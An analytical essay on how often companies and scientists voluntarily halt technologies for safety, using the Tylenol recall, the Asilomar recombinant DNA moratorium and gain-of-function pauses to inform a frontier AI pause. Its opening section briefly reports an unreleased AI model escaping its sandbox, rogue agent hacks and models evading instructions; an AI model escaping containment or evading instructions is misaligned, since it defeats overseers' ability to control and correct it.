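# How often companies and scientists voluntarily halt a technology for safety, and what this suggests about a frontier AI pause

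## What counts as a voluntary halt, and what would a base rate measure?

A voluntary halt is a decision by a company or a group of scientists to stop, suspend or withhold a technology for safety reasons when no law or order requires it. For example, biologists put off certain experiments in 1974 with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and Johnson & Johnson took Tylenol capsules off sale across the United States in 1982. Cases where a company or laboratory had a similar reason to stop but carried on are less well known.

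This history matters now because frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, have paused or delayed some of their training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. By early September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei said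 that no particular incident prompted the delay (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He called a stop to AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely.

One way to judge how much weight that promise should carry is to study Anthropic's finances, its leaders, and what they have said before. Another is to ask how often other organisations have stopped when they had reason to.

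### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long they thought a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on, the book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman points out in *Beware the 'inside view'* that Fox had known about the other teams all along and had still given an optimistic estimate.

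Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting the inside view, which starts from the plans and circumstances of the case at hand, and the outside view, which starts from what happened in similar cases. The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them that ended in a given way is the base rate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo attribute the neglect of base rates to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

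A base rate is only a starting estimate, which a forecaster then adjusts using details of the case. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when all one knows is that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average for women there. One guesses higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Amodei's promise is a similar reason to move an estimate up or down, as is the fact, which he also mentioned, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

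Kahneman writes that the accuracy of Fox's forecast was "surely a fluke". He says the outside view gives a rough indication only "if the reference class is properly chosen", but that condition is hard to meet.

### One event, many reference classes

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was a postponed product, a safety measure by a company that had gone public eleven days earlier, a halt not prompted by an accident, and a concession by a company with close rivals. Each description fits a different set of past cases, and we have no reason to expect the same rate of halting in all of them. The rate is likely to be high if the set is full of recalls, since recalls of goods already sold are routine, and low if it counts only companies that gave up their main product because of a prediction.

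Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many regarded it as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is the frequency of an outcome within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival theories also have versions of it. For instance, someone who takes a probability to be a degree of belief still needs a reason to base that belief on one class rather than another. Hájek's answer to the conceptual part of the problem is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, a developer has no single probability of pausing, only a probability given that it is a particular kind of company. Hájek concedes that the practical part remains, since a forecaster must still choose what to condition on.

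*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A pause by one of a handful of AI companies is an individual case. Lovallo and Kahneman wrote in 2003 that identifying the right class "involves both art and science" (quoted in Collins, *The outside view*). Broadening the class adds cases but makes them less similar to the new one. It is probably sensible to calculate rates for several classes and compare them. The choice of class matters little if the rates are close, but if they differ tenfold, a single figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

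### Three rates that people confuse

Suppose ten companies make the same kind of product for five years. In that time, there are twenty occasions when one of them has a credible safety reason to stop, and on four of them it does. Each of the twenty occasions counts as an opportunity.

The chance of a halt per opportunity is 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. Ten companies over five years make 50 company-years, so the chance per company per year is 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. If scientists call for a moratorium, a suspension of one kind of work by many actors at once, and nine of the ten companies observe it, compliance is 90 percent. Someone could quote any of these figures as "how often companies stop for safety", though the largest is more than ten times the smallest.

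Here, "base rate" means the chance of a halt per opportunity, which comes closest to measuring willingness to stop. Forecasting whether a developer will pause next year requires the yearly figure, which also depends on how often opportunities arise. In the example, each company has 0.4 opportunities a year and a 20 percent chance of halting at each, which gives the yearly figure of 8 percent. If credible warnings became twice as frequent, the yearly figure would double even if no company became more cautious. Warnings could easily become more frequent in AI, where incidents of models evading instructions mounted during 2026.

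Compliance is a different measure, because it can be measured only after somebody has organised a moratorium. A high compliance rate therefore doesn't account for cases where nobody called for one. It may also include people who never intended to do the work and so gave up nothing. Counting every participant equally can also mislead, because 90 percent compliance may slow the technology very little if the one company that refuses is the leader.

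"Credible" is hard to define. If an analyst counts only the warnings that later proved right, the rate excludes false alarms and gives no credit to companies that sensibly ignored them. If the analyst counts only the occasions when a board seriously debated stopping, the rate will be too high, because many boards never have that debate. The fairest test is whether a warning was credible given what the company or the scientists knew at the time, though individual cases will still be open to dispute.

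### The missing denominator

Most collections of past restraint are lists of halts. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a careful example, looks for technologies from which some actor might have expected substantial value, but which that actor did not pursue because of downsides that would fall mainly on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, and they record how much value the actor gave up and why. This is a good way to learn how restraint comes about. It cannot show how common restraint is, because that would require also counting the actors who faced the same temptation and went ahead, and the project does not look for them.

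Kahneman avoided this problem by asking Fox about every team Fox could remember at the same stage, including the ones that gave up. Looking only at published textbooks would have suggested that all teams finish.

The denominator is hard to find because a company can drop a project over safety doubts, or decide not to, without telling anyone. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. That halt is on record partly because he chose to describe it afterwards. Refusals to halt are even harder to see. If an engineer raises a concern, a manager judges the risk acceptable, and the product ships without anything going wrong, outsiders never hear of it.

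Refusals and delays tend to become public only when an accident, a lawsuit or an official inquiry exposes them. Johnson & Johnson took six days to recall Tylenol in 1982. In January 2010, it expanded a recall of Tylenol to other medicines because of reports of nausea, some twenty months after consumers began to complain and only after an investigation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles*. A list of famous halts would leave out the 2010 recall, which business schools do not teach as a model of responsibility.

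Unrecorded halts make the estimated rate too low, unrecorded refusals to halt make it too high, and the two errors are unlikely to cancel out. Unrecorded refusals are probably more common, because carrying on is the default and often requires no decision. If so, the well-known cases overstate how often people stop.

### Coding a case

Halts in biology, medicine and computing have little in common on the surface. Eight questions make them comparable.

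| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | A company, several companies, a group of scientists, a funder or a government |
| How free was the decision? | *Unforced*: no authority was pressing for the halt. *Threatened*: the halt forestalled likely regulation, litigation or loss of funds. *Ordered*: an authority imposed it |
| Had harm occurred? | Harm had occurred, or people only predicted it |
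| What did stopping cost? | Money, sales, time or a lead over rivals, compared with what would have happened anyway |
| Could rivals continue? | Whether competitors were free to go on, and whether they did |
| Was the halt full or partial? | *Full*: the whole activity stopped. *Partial*: some of it went on |
| How long did it last? | The time until the same activity resumed |
| What ended it? | A technical fix, new rules, an expiry date, commercial pressure, or nothing so far |

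An ordered halt is not voluntary, but it still belongs in the comparison because people often remember ordered or threatened halts as free choices. A threatened halt is evidence about regulators and courts as much as about the company, so it is little help in forecasting what the company would do without them.

A recall is the removal or repair of a product already sold, and most recalls are legally voluntary. A pause is a temporary halt in training or developing AI models. Withholding a finished model from release is not a pause, because the developer has the model and can go on to train the next one. By this definition, Anthropic's delay in November is a partial pause, even if Amodei rejects a pause of AI development as a whole. A trigger is a condition under which an actor has said in advance that it will halt. Amodei's statement that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress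 by January is unsatisfactory is close to a trigger, but it lets the company decide what is satisfactory.

### A worked example: the Tylenol recall

Before the autumn of 1982, Tylenol was the leading American painkiller. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) reports that it brought in an estimated 7 percent of Johnson & Johnson's worldwide sales and 15 to 20 percent of its profits. On 30 September, reporters told the company that people in Chicago had died after taking Extra-Strength capsules that contained cyanide. Seven people died in all. The poisoned capsules came from two different factories, which persuaded the company that someone had tampered with them in Chicago. So harm had already occurred, although the manufacturer had not caused it.

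Johnson & Johnson first recalled two production lots. On Monday 4 October its chairman, James Burke, went to Washington to argue for recalling every Extra-Strength capsule in the country, but the FBI and the FDA both advised against it. The FBI did not want the poisoner to see a major corporation forced to give in, and the FDA thought a recall might cause more anxiety than it relieved. On Tuesday, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA changed its mind, and Johnson & Johnson recalled all Tylenol capsules, about 31 million bottles.

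On these facts the recall looks unforced, but the company had less choice than most accounts suggest. Within 48 hours Chicago's mayor, Jane Byrne, had moved against Tylenol products in the city, according to the Chicago History Museum, and the city's ban on selling them was still in force in mid-November (Behof, 1982). *NYT Foster Obit Repeats Tylenol PR Myths* (2013), in the trade publication O'Dwyer's, adds that nearly every store in the country had cleared its shelves before the national recall began. "Unforced" is still the better code, because the national authorities were urging the company not to act. A stricter coder could take the Chicago ban as a sign of more bans to come and code the recall as "threatened".

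Johnson & Johnson put the cost of the Tylenol recall at $100 million before tax, or just under 2 percent of a year's sales, and took a $50 million charge after tax. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) reports that Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 37 percent to 7 percent. Some of that fall would have happened without the recall, because frightened customers would have stopped buying Tylenol anyway. The parent company's size also helped. Burke told Moore that the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company.

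Rivals were free to continue, and they expanded. American Home Products ran both of its plants for Anacin-3, which has the same active ingredient as Tylenol, around the clock. The halt was also partial. Capsules made up 35 to 40 percent of the Tylenol line, and Tylenol's maker kept selling tablets and offered to replace customers' capsules with them.

The length of the Tylenol halt depends on which date counts as its end. Johnson & Johnson unveiled a new package with three seals on 11 November, 37 days after the national recall, and O'Dwyer's treats that date as the return to market. But Behof reported that the new packages would start to reach stores a few weeks later and would be in most stores by 1 January, so two to three months is more accurate. A cheap technical fix ended the halt, at an estimated 2.4 cents a package. A year later, Tylenol's market share was back to 30 percent.

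The seals did not remove the hazard. In 1986 another woman died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide, and this time Johnson & Johnson stopped selling over-the-counter capsules. The trade association for makers of non-prescription drugs announced that it would not follow. Bristol-Myers was among the companies that kept selling capsules, and that June a murderer poisoned some of its Excedrin. A list of famous halts records the 1982 recall as one halt from one opportunity. Including the 1986 decisions adds a second halt by Johnson & Johnson and a refusal by every competitor that kept selling capsules.

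## How did biologists stop recombinant DNA experiments in 1974–75, and who complied?

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. Seven months later, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, voted to resume the work under safeguards. No law required the halt, the experiments had not hurt anyone, and the eleven included the two men who had done most to make the work possible. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" precedent for scientists governing themselves. The halt was narrower than that reputation implies, and it is hard to establish who complied with it.

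### From one laboratory to a public request

The laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to stop. Berg was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and grow the product in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object.

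*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules for this work. Berg asked other scientists for their views, and some told him not to go past a certain point until they knew more. That autumn he told his group they would postpone putting the hybrid into bacteria. A co-worker left the following spring, which made the postponement indefinite.

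Berg's halt was partial, since his laboratory went on joining DNA molecules in the test tube. The halt also did not bind anyone else. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that in the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Mertz had been unable to do that kind of experiment because of safety concerns. Cohen and Boyer later obtained the patents on the method.

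By then the technique had become easy, because Boyer's laboratory had found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the participants who were still there talked for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee to study the problem, but did not ask anyone to stop the experiments.

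The work continued for thirteen months after the June 1973 conference. Biologists put toad DNA into *E. coli*, where it produced RNA, and prepared fruit-fly DNA for the same procedure. Most of the people at the conference had agreed that there was a potential hazard, so June 1973 counts as a case in which scientists could have halted the work but did not.

The Academy asked Berg to lead its committee. Meanwhile, scientists were requesting plasmids for the same tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalls in Time's *Doomsday*. On 17 April 1974 he gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Four more scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, joined them in signing a letter that appeared in *Science* on 26 July.

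### What the letter asked for

In the letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, divided experiments as follows.

| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| *Type 1*: making new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins which their strain lacks, or that combine resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature | Defer |
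| *Type 2*: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other self-copying DNA | Defer |
| Linking other animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully |
| Other recombinant DNA work, such as plasmids whose combination of resistances already exists in nature | None |

The signers urged caution about animal DNA because many animal cells contain sequences also found in certain tumour viruses. But they asked only that such work "not be undertaken lightly", so scientists could go on cloning toad or fruit-fly genes. Accounts that describe a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research, such as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, make the halt sound broader than it was.

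Berg and his colleagues set no end date for the pause, but asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

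The best evidence that the letter stopped work already under way comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama. Within about a month, Curtiss had sent the signers a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to other biologists. He promised to stop the Type 1 experiments he was doing and not to start any of Type 2. Ephraim Anderson, who studied plasmids at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, objected to the letter. He wrote in to say that the Academy could have been less pompous, because *Nature* had dropped a word when it reprinted the letter, which made it look like a ban on research he had done for years.

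### How the halt ended

About 150 scientists came to Asilomar on 24 February 1975, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was no one else to turn to.

Much of the argument was about containment. Physical containment uses equipment and procedures to keep an organism inside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, also pressed for biological containment, which means using bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer virus on paper by morning. When James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without the categories of restriction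 that one working group had proposed, Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

The evidence had changed little. Berg and Singer (1995) conceded in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the conference had few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment. The letter had given two conditions for resuming, and the participants relied on the second, having a way to prevent spread, even though some of the safer organisms did not yet exist.

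On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke about negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The next morning Brenner proposed testing opinion on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands. Four or five people voted against the full statement, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

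Within a day, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (standard practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also banned some lines of research. Unlike the 1974 request, they were a condition of funding from the NIH, which paid for most recombinant DNA work in the United States.

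### Did everyone comply?

Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, that no violations of the voluntary phase of the moratorium "are known to have occurred". Berg and Singer, and the National Library of Medicine, make the stronger claim that it was "universally observed". The evidence supports only Cook-Deegan's claim, because nobody could check compliance. The moratorium had no register of experiments, no inspectors and no penalties, and the NIH committee first met only after the moratorium had ended.

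Even so, compliance was probably high among university scientists in the West. Biologists gain little from experiments they can't publish, and a paper describing a Type 2 experiment from the autumn of 1974 would have shown that its author had broken the moratorium. The field was also small enough for news to spread. Pollack, for example, had learned of Berg's plan from a student on a summer course. Historians have interviewed many participants in the fifty years since, and a serious breach would probably have been discovered.

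However, the same community did not always keep its promises. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share certain hybrid viruses unless recipients agreed in writing to take precautions. The NIH adopted his policy for potentially hazardous viruses, but according to Fredrickson, a number of the researchers who signed did not follow the agreement.

The best-known breach came in early 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH committee had approved pBR322 in January, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. Cook-Deegan concludes that Ullrich, who had been in the country for six months, at first misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for rat growth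 hormone. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, but he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. UCSF announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt, which became public only when *Science* ran a story on 30 September. The NIH and the university investigated and took no further action, though a federal judge in a later patent case found facts that they had missed.

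The moratorium had ended two years earlier, so this did not breach it. The 1974 letter had also only asked scientists to weigh experiments like cloning a rat gene. Ullrich broke a written rule attached to federal money, whereas someone who ignored the letter would have broken no rule. The case still helps in judging the moratorium because it shows how slowly a breach could surface. Even with guidelines, committees and a certification procedure in place, the public did not find out until almost eight months after that laboratory meeting. A quiet breach in 1974, when none of those existed, would have been easier to hide.

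Cook-Deegan knows of only one other real violation of the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. A widely reported allegation against Charles Thomas of Harvard turned out to concern missing paperwork. Thomas said publicly that the dangers were imaginary, but the people in his laboratory agreed that he followed the rules.

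No one can calculate a compliance rate for the moratorium because nobody counted the laboratories that had planned Type 1 or Type 2 experiments. Curtiss gave something up, but many of the scientists who "observed" the moratorium had not planned any such experiments.

The claim that scientists "universally" complied is least convincing for the Soviet Union. The letter was addressed to scientists throughout the world, and Soviet biologists attended Asilomar. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its delegation were involved. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article Cobb wrote for *Nature*, adds that Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to work on weapons in return for much more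 laboratory funding. At the meeting they let their hosts keep believing that Soviet science was far behind. At the close, a Soviet spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

Neither account dates a particular Soviet experiment to the seven months of the moratorium, so they do not prove a breach. But it is fair to say that the Soviet programme never took part. A weapons programme has an obvious use for bacteria with new toxins or antibiotic resistance, which were the subject of Type 1, and its scientists did not need to publish. The programme also continued despite the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed and which came into effect on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

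### Why stopping was cheap

In July 1974 the technique was little more than a year old, and according to the letter, "several groups" were planning to use it. The leading researchers knew one another, and many of them signed. Most depended on money from the NIH, which supported laboratories in Europe as well as the United States and was the main sponsor of the Asilomar meeting. The NIH had not ordered anyone to stop, but few biologists would have wanted to explain to their funder why they had ignored a request from the National Academy. In Europe, Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how to respond to the letter, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization had a key role in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

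No company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA, and Boyer's company, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. But Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and the patent eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the inventors. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before Asilomar. Berg kept quiet about it because the participants might have concluded that the meeting was meant to restart the research so that Stanford could profit. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the technology for safety, but Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated its use in the cloning races that followed. Still, a delay of a few months costs a patent applicant little compared with a company that loses sales every day its product is off the market.

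Scientists who put off an experiment in August 1974 also knew that a meeting would review the question early the next year, and most expected to resume. If their competitors waited too, they would not fall behind in publishing. The insulin work of 1977 suggests what happens when competitors don't wait. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments, and that scientists were asking how the Californians had been so quick.

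A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar suggests how much the 1975 meeting's small scale and single subject helped. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met there to discuss artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, pathogens and other subjects. Cobb, who took part, reports that it soon became clear they could not agree on even one document per theme. The organisers published 27 statements, each needing support from only a tenth of those present. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also attended in 1975, regretted the lack of a clear agenda. According to Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, he thought the original meeting "was really good".

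### What the critics say

Some scientists thought from the start that the halt was unnecessary. Berg and Singer accept that the "overwhelming assessment today" is that those who saw no risk were right, after millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. That does not make the halt a mistake, because the signers could not have known this in 1974. But anyone who counts the case as a success for caution should acknowledge that biologists gave up a few months of work for a danger that proved imaginary.

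Others object that the organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The organisers excluded weapons because, they said, the new convention already dealt with them. Susan Wright, a historian whom Wain-Hobson quotes, regards the conference as "inherently political". She thinks it existed to support a decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude the largest questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Berg and Singer reply that the choice was deliberate, because there was little time, the applications were speculative, and the urgent matter was whether the experiments would make people ill. This is a reasonable defence for leaving out human genetic engineering, but a weaker one for leaving out weapons, given what Cobb reports about the Soviet delegation.

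The public had almost no part in the decision. During the conference, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter. Its signers, themselves biologists, argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, and asked for the moratorium to continue until others had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter, and voted the next day to resume the experiments. Berg and Singer respond that the scientists' openness led to a responsible public debate, which eventually produced a consensus for the measured approach that many of the scientists supported.

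It matters more for the coding whether the scientists acted to avoid legislation. Cobb thinks the participants in 1975 accepted restrictions because they feared harsher federal regulation. Berg and Singer count avoiding restrictive national laws among the benefits. If that was their aim, the scientists nearly failed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium, which it lifted in early 1977, and members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over the next few years, none of which passed. Fredrickson suggests that the scientists had put their freedom at risk by restricting themselves. The rules may even have helped industry. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation enabled biotechnology companies in the Boston area to operate.

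### Coding the case

| Question | The moratorium of 1974–75 |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | A group of scientists, with the endorsement of a National Academy body |
| How free was the decision? | Unforced |
| Had harm occurred? | No, only predicted |
| What did stopping cost? | Some months of delay to certain experiments, and no sales |
| Could rivals continue? | Yes, but there is no known case in the West |
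| Was the halt full or partial? | Partial |
| How long did it last? | Seven months |
| What ended it? | A vote to resume under new safety rules |

The code "unforced" applies to the July 1974 halt because no authority was pressing for one and the scientists were themselves asking the NIH to act. The fear of regulation that Cobb describes and the lawyers' warnings came in February 1975, when the participants were deciding how to resume. The 1976 guidelines need a separate code because they ordered anyone who depended on NIH money to halt the prohibited experiments.

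Biologists had at least four opportunities to halt recombinant DNA experiments. Berg stopped in 1971, attendees at the Gordon Conference did not ask anyone to stop in 1973, the eleven signers and their colleagues stopped in 1974, and participants at Asilomar declined to extend the moratorium in 1975. Two halts in four opportunities is a weak base rate, because many of the same people were involved each time and each decision affected the next.

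The voluntary halt lasted seven months, counting from the letter's publication on 26 July 1974 to the vote on 27 February 1975. Thorsteinson, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, also counts seven months, while Fredrickson writes of six. Counting to the NIH guidelines of July 1976 would give about 24 months, but seven is the better figure because federal rules had replaced the voluntary halt by then. Some scientists waited longer in practice, because the new rules required high-containment laboratories, which were scarce, or weakened organisms that no one had yet made.

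## Was the pause on gain-of-function research voluntary?

Gain-of-function research has paused three times. Influenza researchers chose the first pause, in January 2012, though under pressure. The US government imposed most of the second, in 2014, and all of the third, in 2025. Biologists have rarely suspended their own work since Asilomar. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and could name only one in the United States besides the 2012 pause, the recombinant DNA moratorium.

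Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens one it already has. Most of this research is uncontroversial. The dispute is over the small part that could make a virus or other pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. Defenders say this work helps scientists prepare vaccines and treatments and predict how viruses will evolve. Critics fear an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic, or that someone could misuse the published results.

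### The researchers' pause of 2012

Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands led one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. On 20 December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to print only the teams' main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, had advised the government to do this.

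One month later, both teams and influenza researchers from other countries announced a voluntary 60-day pause. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) explains that the pause covered research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and further experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. The Independent counted 39 signatories.

The signers wrote that their laboratories were secure, without conceding that their work was unsafe, but said that the public was worried and governments needed time to find solutions. Unlike the scientists who raised the alarm about their own research in 1974, the signers in 2012 were responding to alarm that had already reached the government.

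The head of the panel that had just advised the government to restrict publication also urged the researchers to pause. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre that covers infectious disease, names Paul Keim, the chair of the NSABB, as a promoter of the pause along with Fouchier and Kawaoka. The pause is better coded as "threatened" than as unforced, because the government had already intervened once and NIH paid for research of this kind. A lenient coder could still call it unforced, since no agency had told the researchers to stop the experiments.

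The two leading teams also gave up less by stopping than they might have, because they had already finished the disputed experiments and submitted their papers. The pause delayed their follow-up work but did not put their credit for the discovery at risk. A pause a year earlier would have been a harder test of their willingness to stop.

The 60 days ran out in March 2012, but the researchers did not resume. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the pause had served its purpose. They wrote that experienced professionals had analysed the risks, and that some governments had adopted new policies while others had decided not to. The reviews disagreed about laboratory containment, which has four biosafety levels, with level 4 the strictest. The Dutch commission on genetic modification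 told its government that the enhanced level 3 conditions in Erasmus's original permit were still adequate, while Canada's public health agency had concluded that viruses able to spread efficiently between people required level 4.

The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with another letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. In it, they called enhanced level 3 appropriate for the work and accepted that some countries, such as Canada, might require level 4. They acknowledged the risks but argued that the benefits were greater because a virus that spreads between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. That argument is incomplete, because a natural threat makes the research more useful only if the results help people prepare for it, and a laboratory accident would be an additional risk.

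The pause lasted about a year, six times as long as planned, but the researchers did not wait for the American rules. They resumed work in January, and the US government released two new policies for research on dangerous pathogens on 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a second pause. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives a recent series of accidents at government laboratories as the reason. One involved anthrax at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to *White House to Cut Funding for Risky Biological Study* (2014), a New York Times report reprinted in Modern Ghana. Although anthrax is a bacterial disease and the pause covered only viruses, the accident showed that a leading federal laboratory could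 make a serious mistake, which gave reason to doubt assurances about other laboratories.

The pause applied to research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, which spread through the air and can cause pandemics. The U.S. Government (2014) said it would release no new funding for projects reasonably expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. Scientists could still study natural strains, monitor outbreaks and run computer models. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

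How much choice a laboratory had depended on how it was funded. In answers to common questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) distinguished between several groups:

| Who paid for the work | What the government did | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A new federal grant or contract | Withheld the money | Ordered |
| An existing federal contract | Stopped the work | Ordered |
| An existing federal grant | Asked for a "voluntary pause" | Threatened |
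| Private or foreign funders | Encouraged researchers to join the pause | A request, with no known response |

The government therefore denied grant holders new money for the paused research, but it did not otherwise order them all to stop. The White House did not have the power to close down research it disliked, as Motherboard pointed out, so it used its power as a funder. A funder can usually call off work it has bought under a contract, but it has less control over a grant once it has made the award, because a grant supports a scientist's own project. Still, a scientist who ignored the request would soon have had to ask the same agency for another grant, so "threatened" describes the position of existing grant holders better than "voluntary" does.

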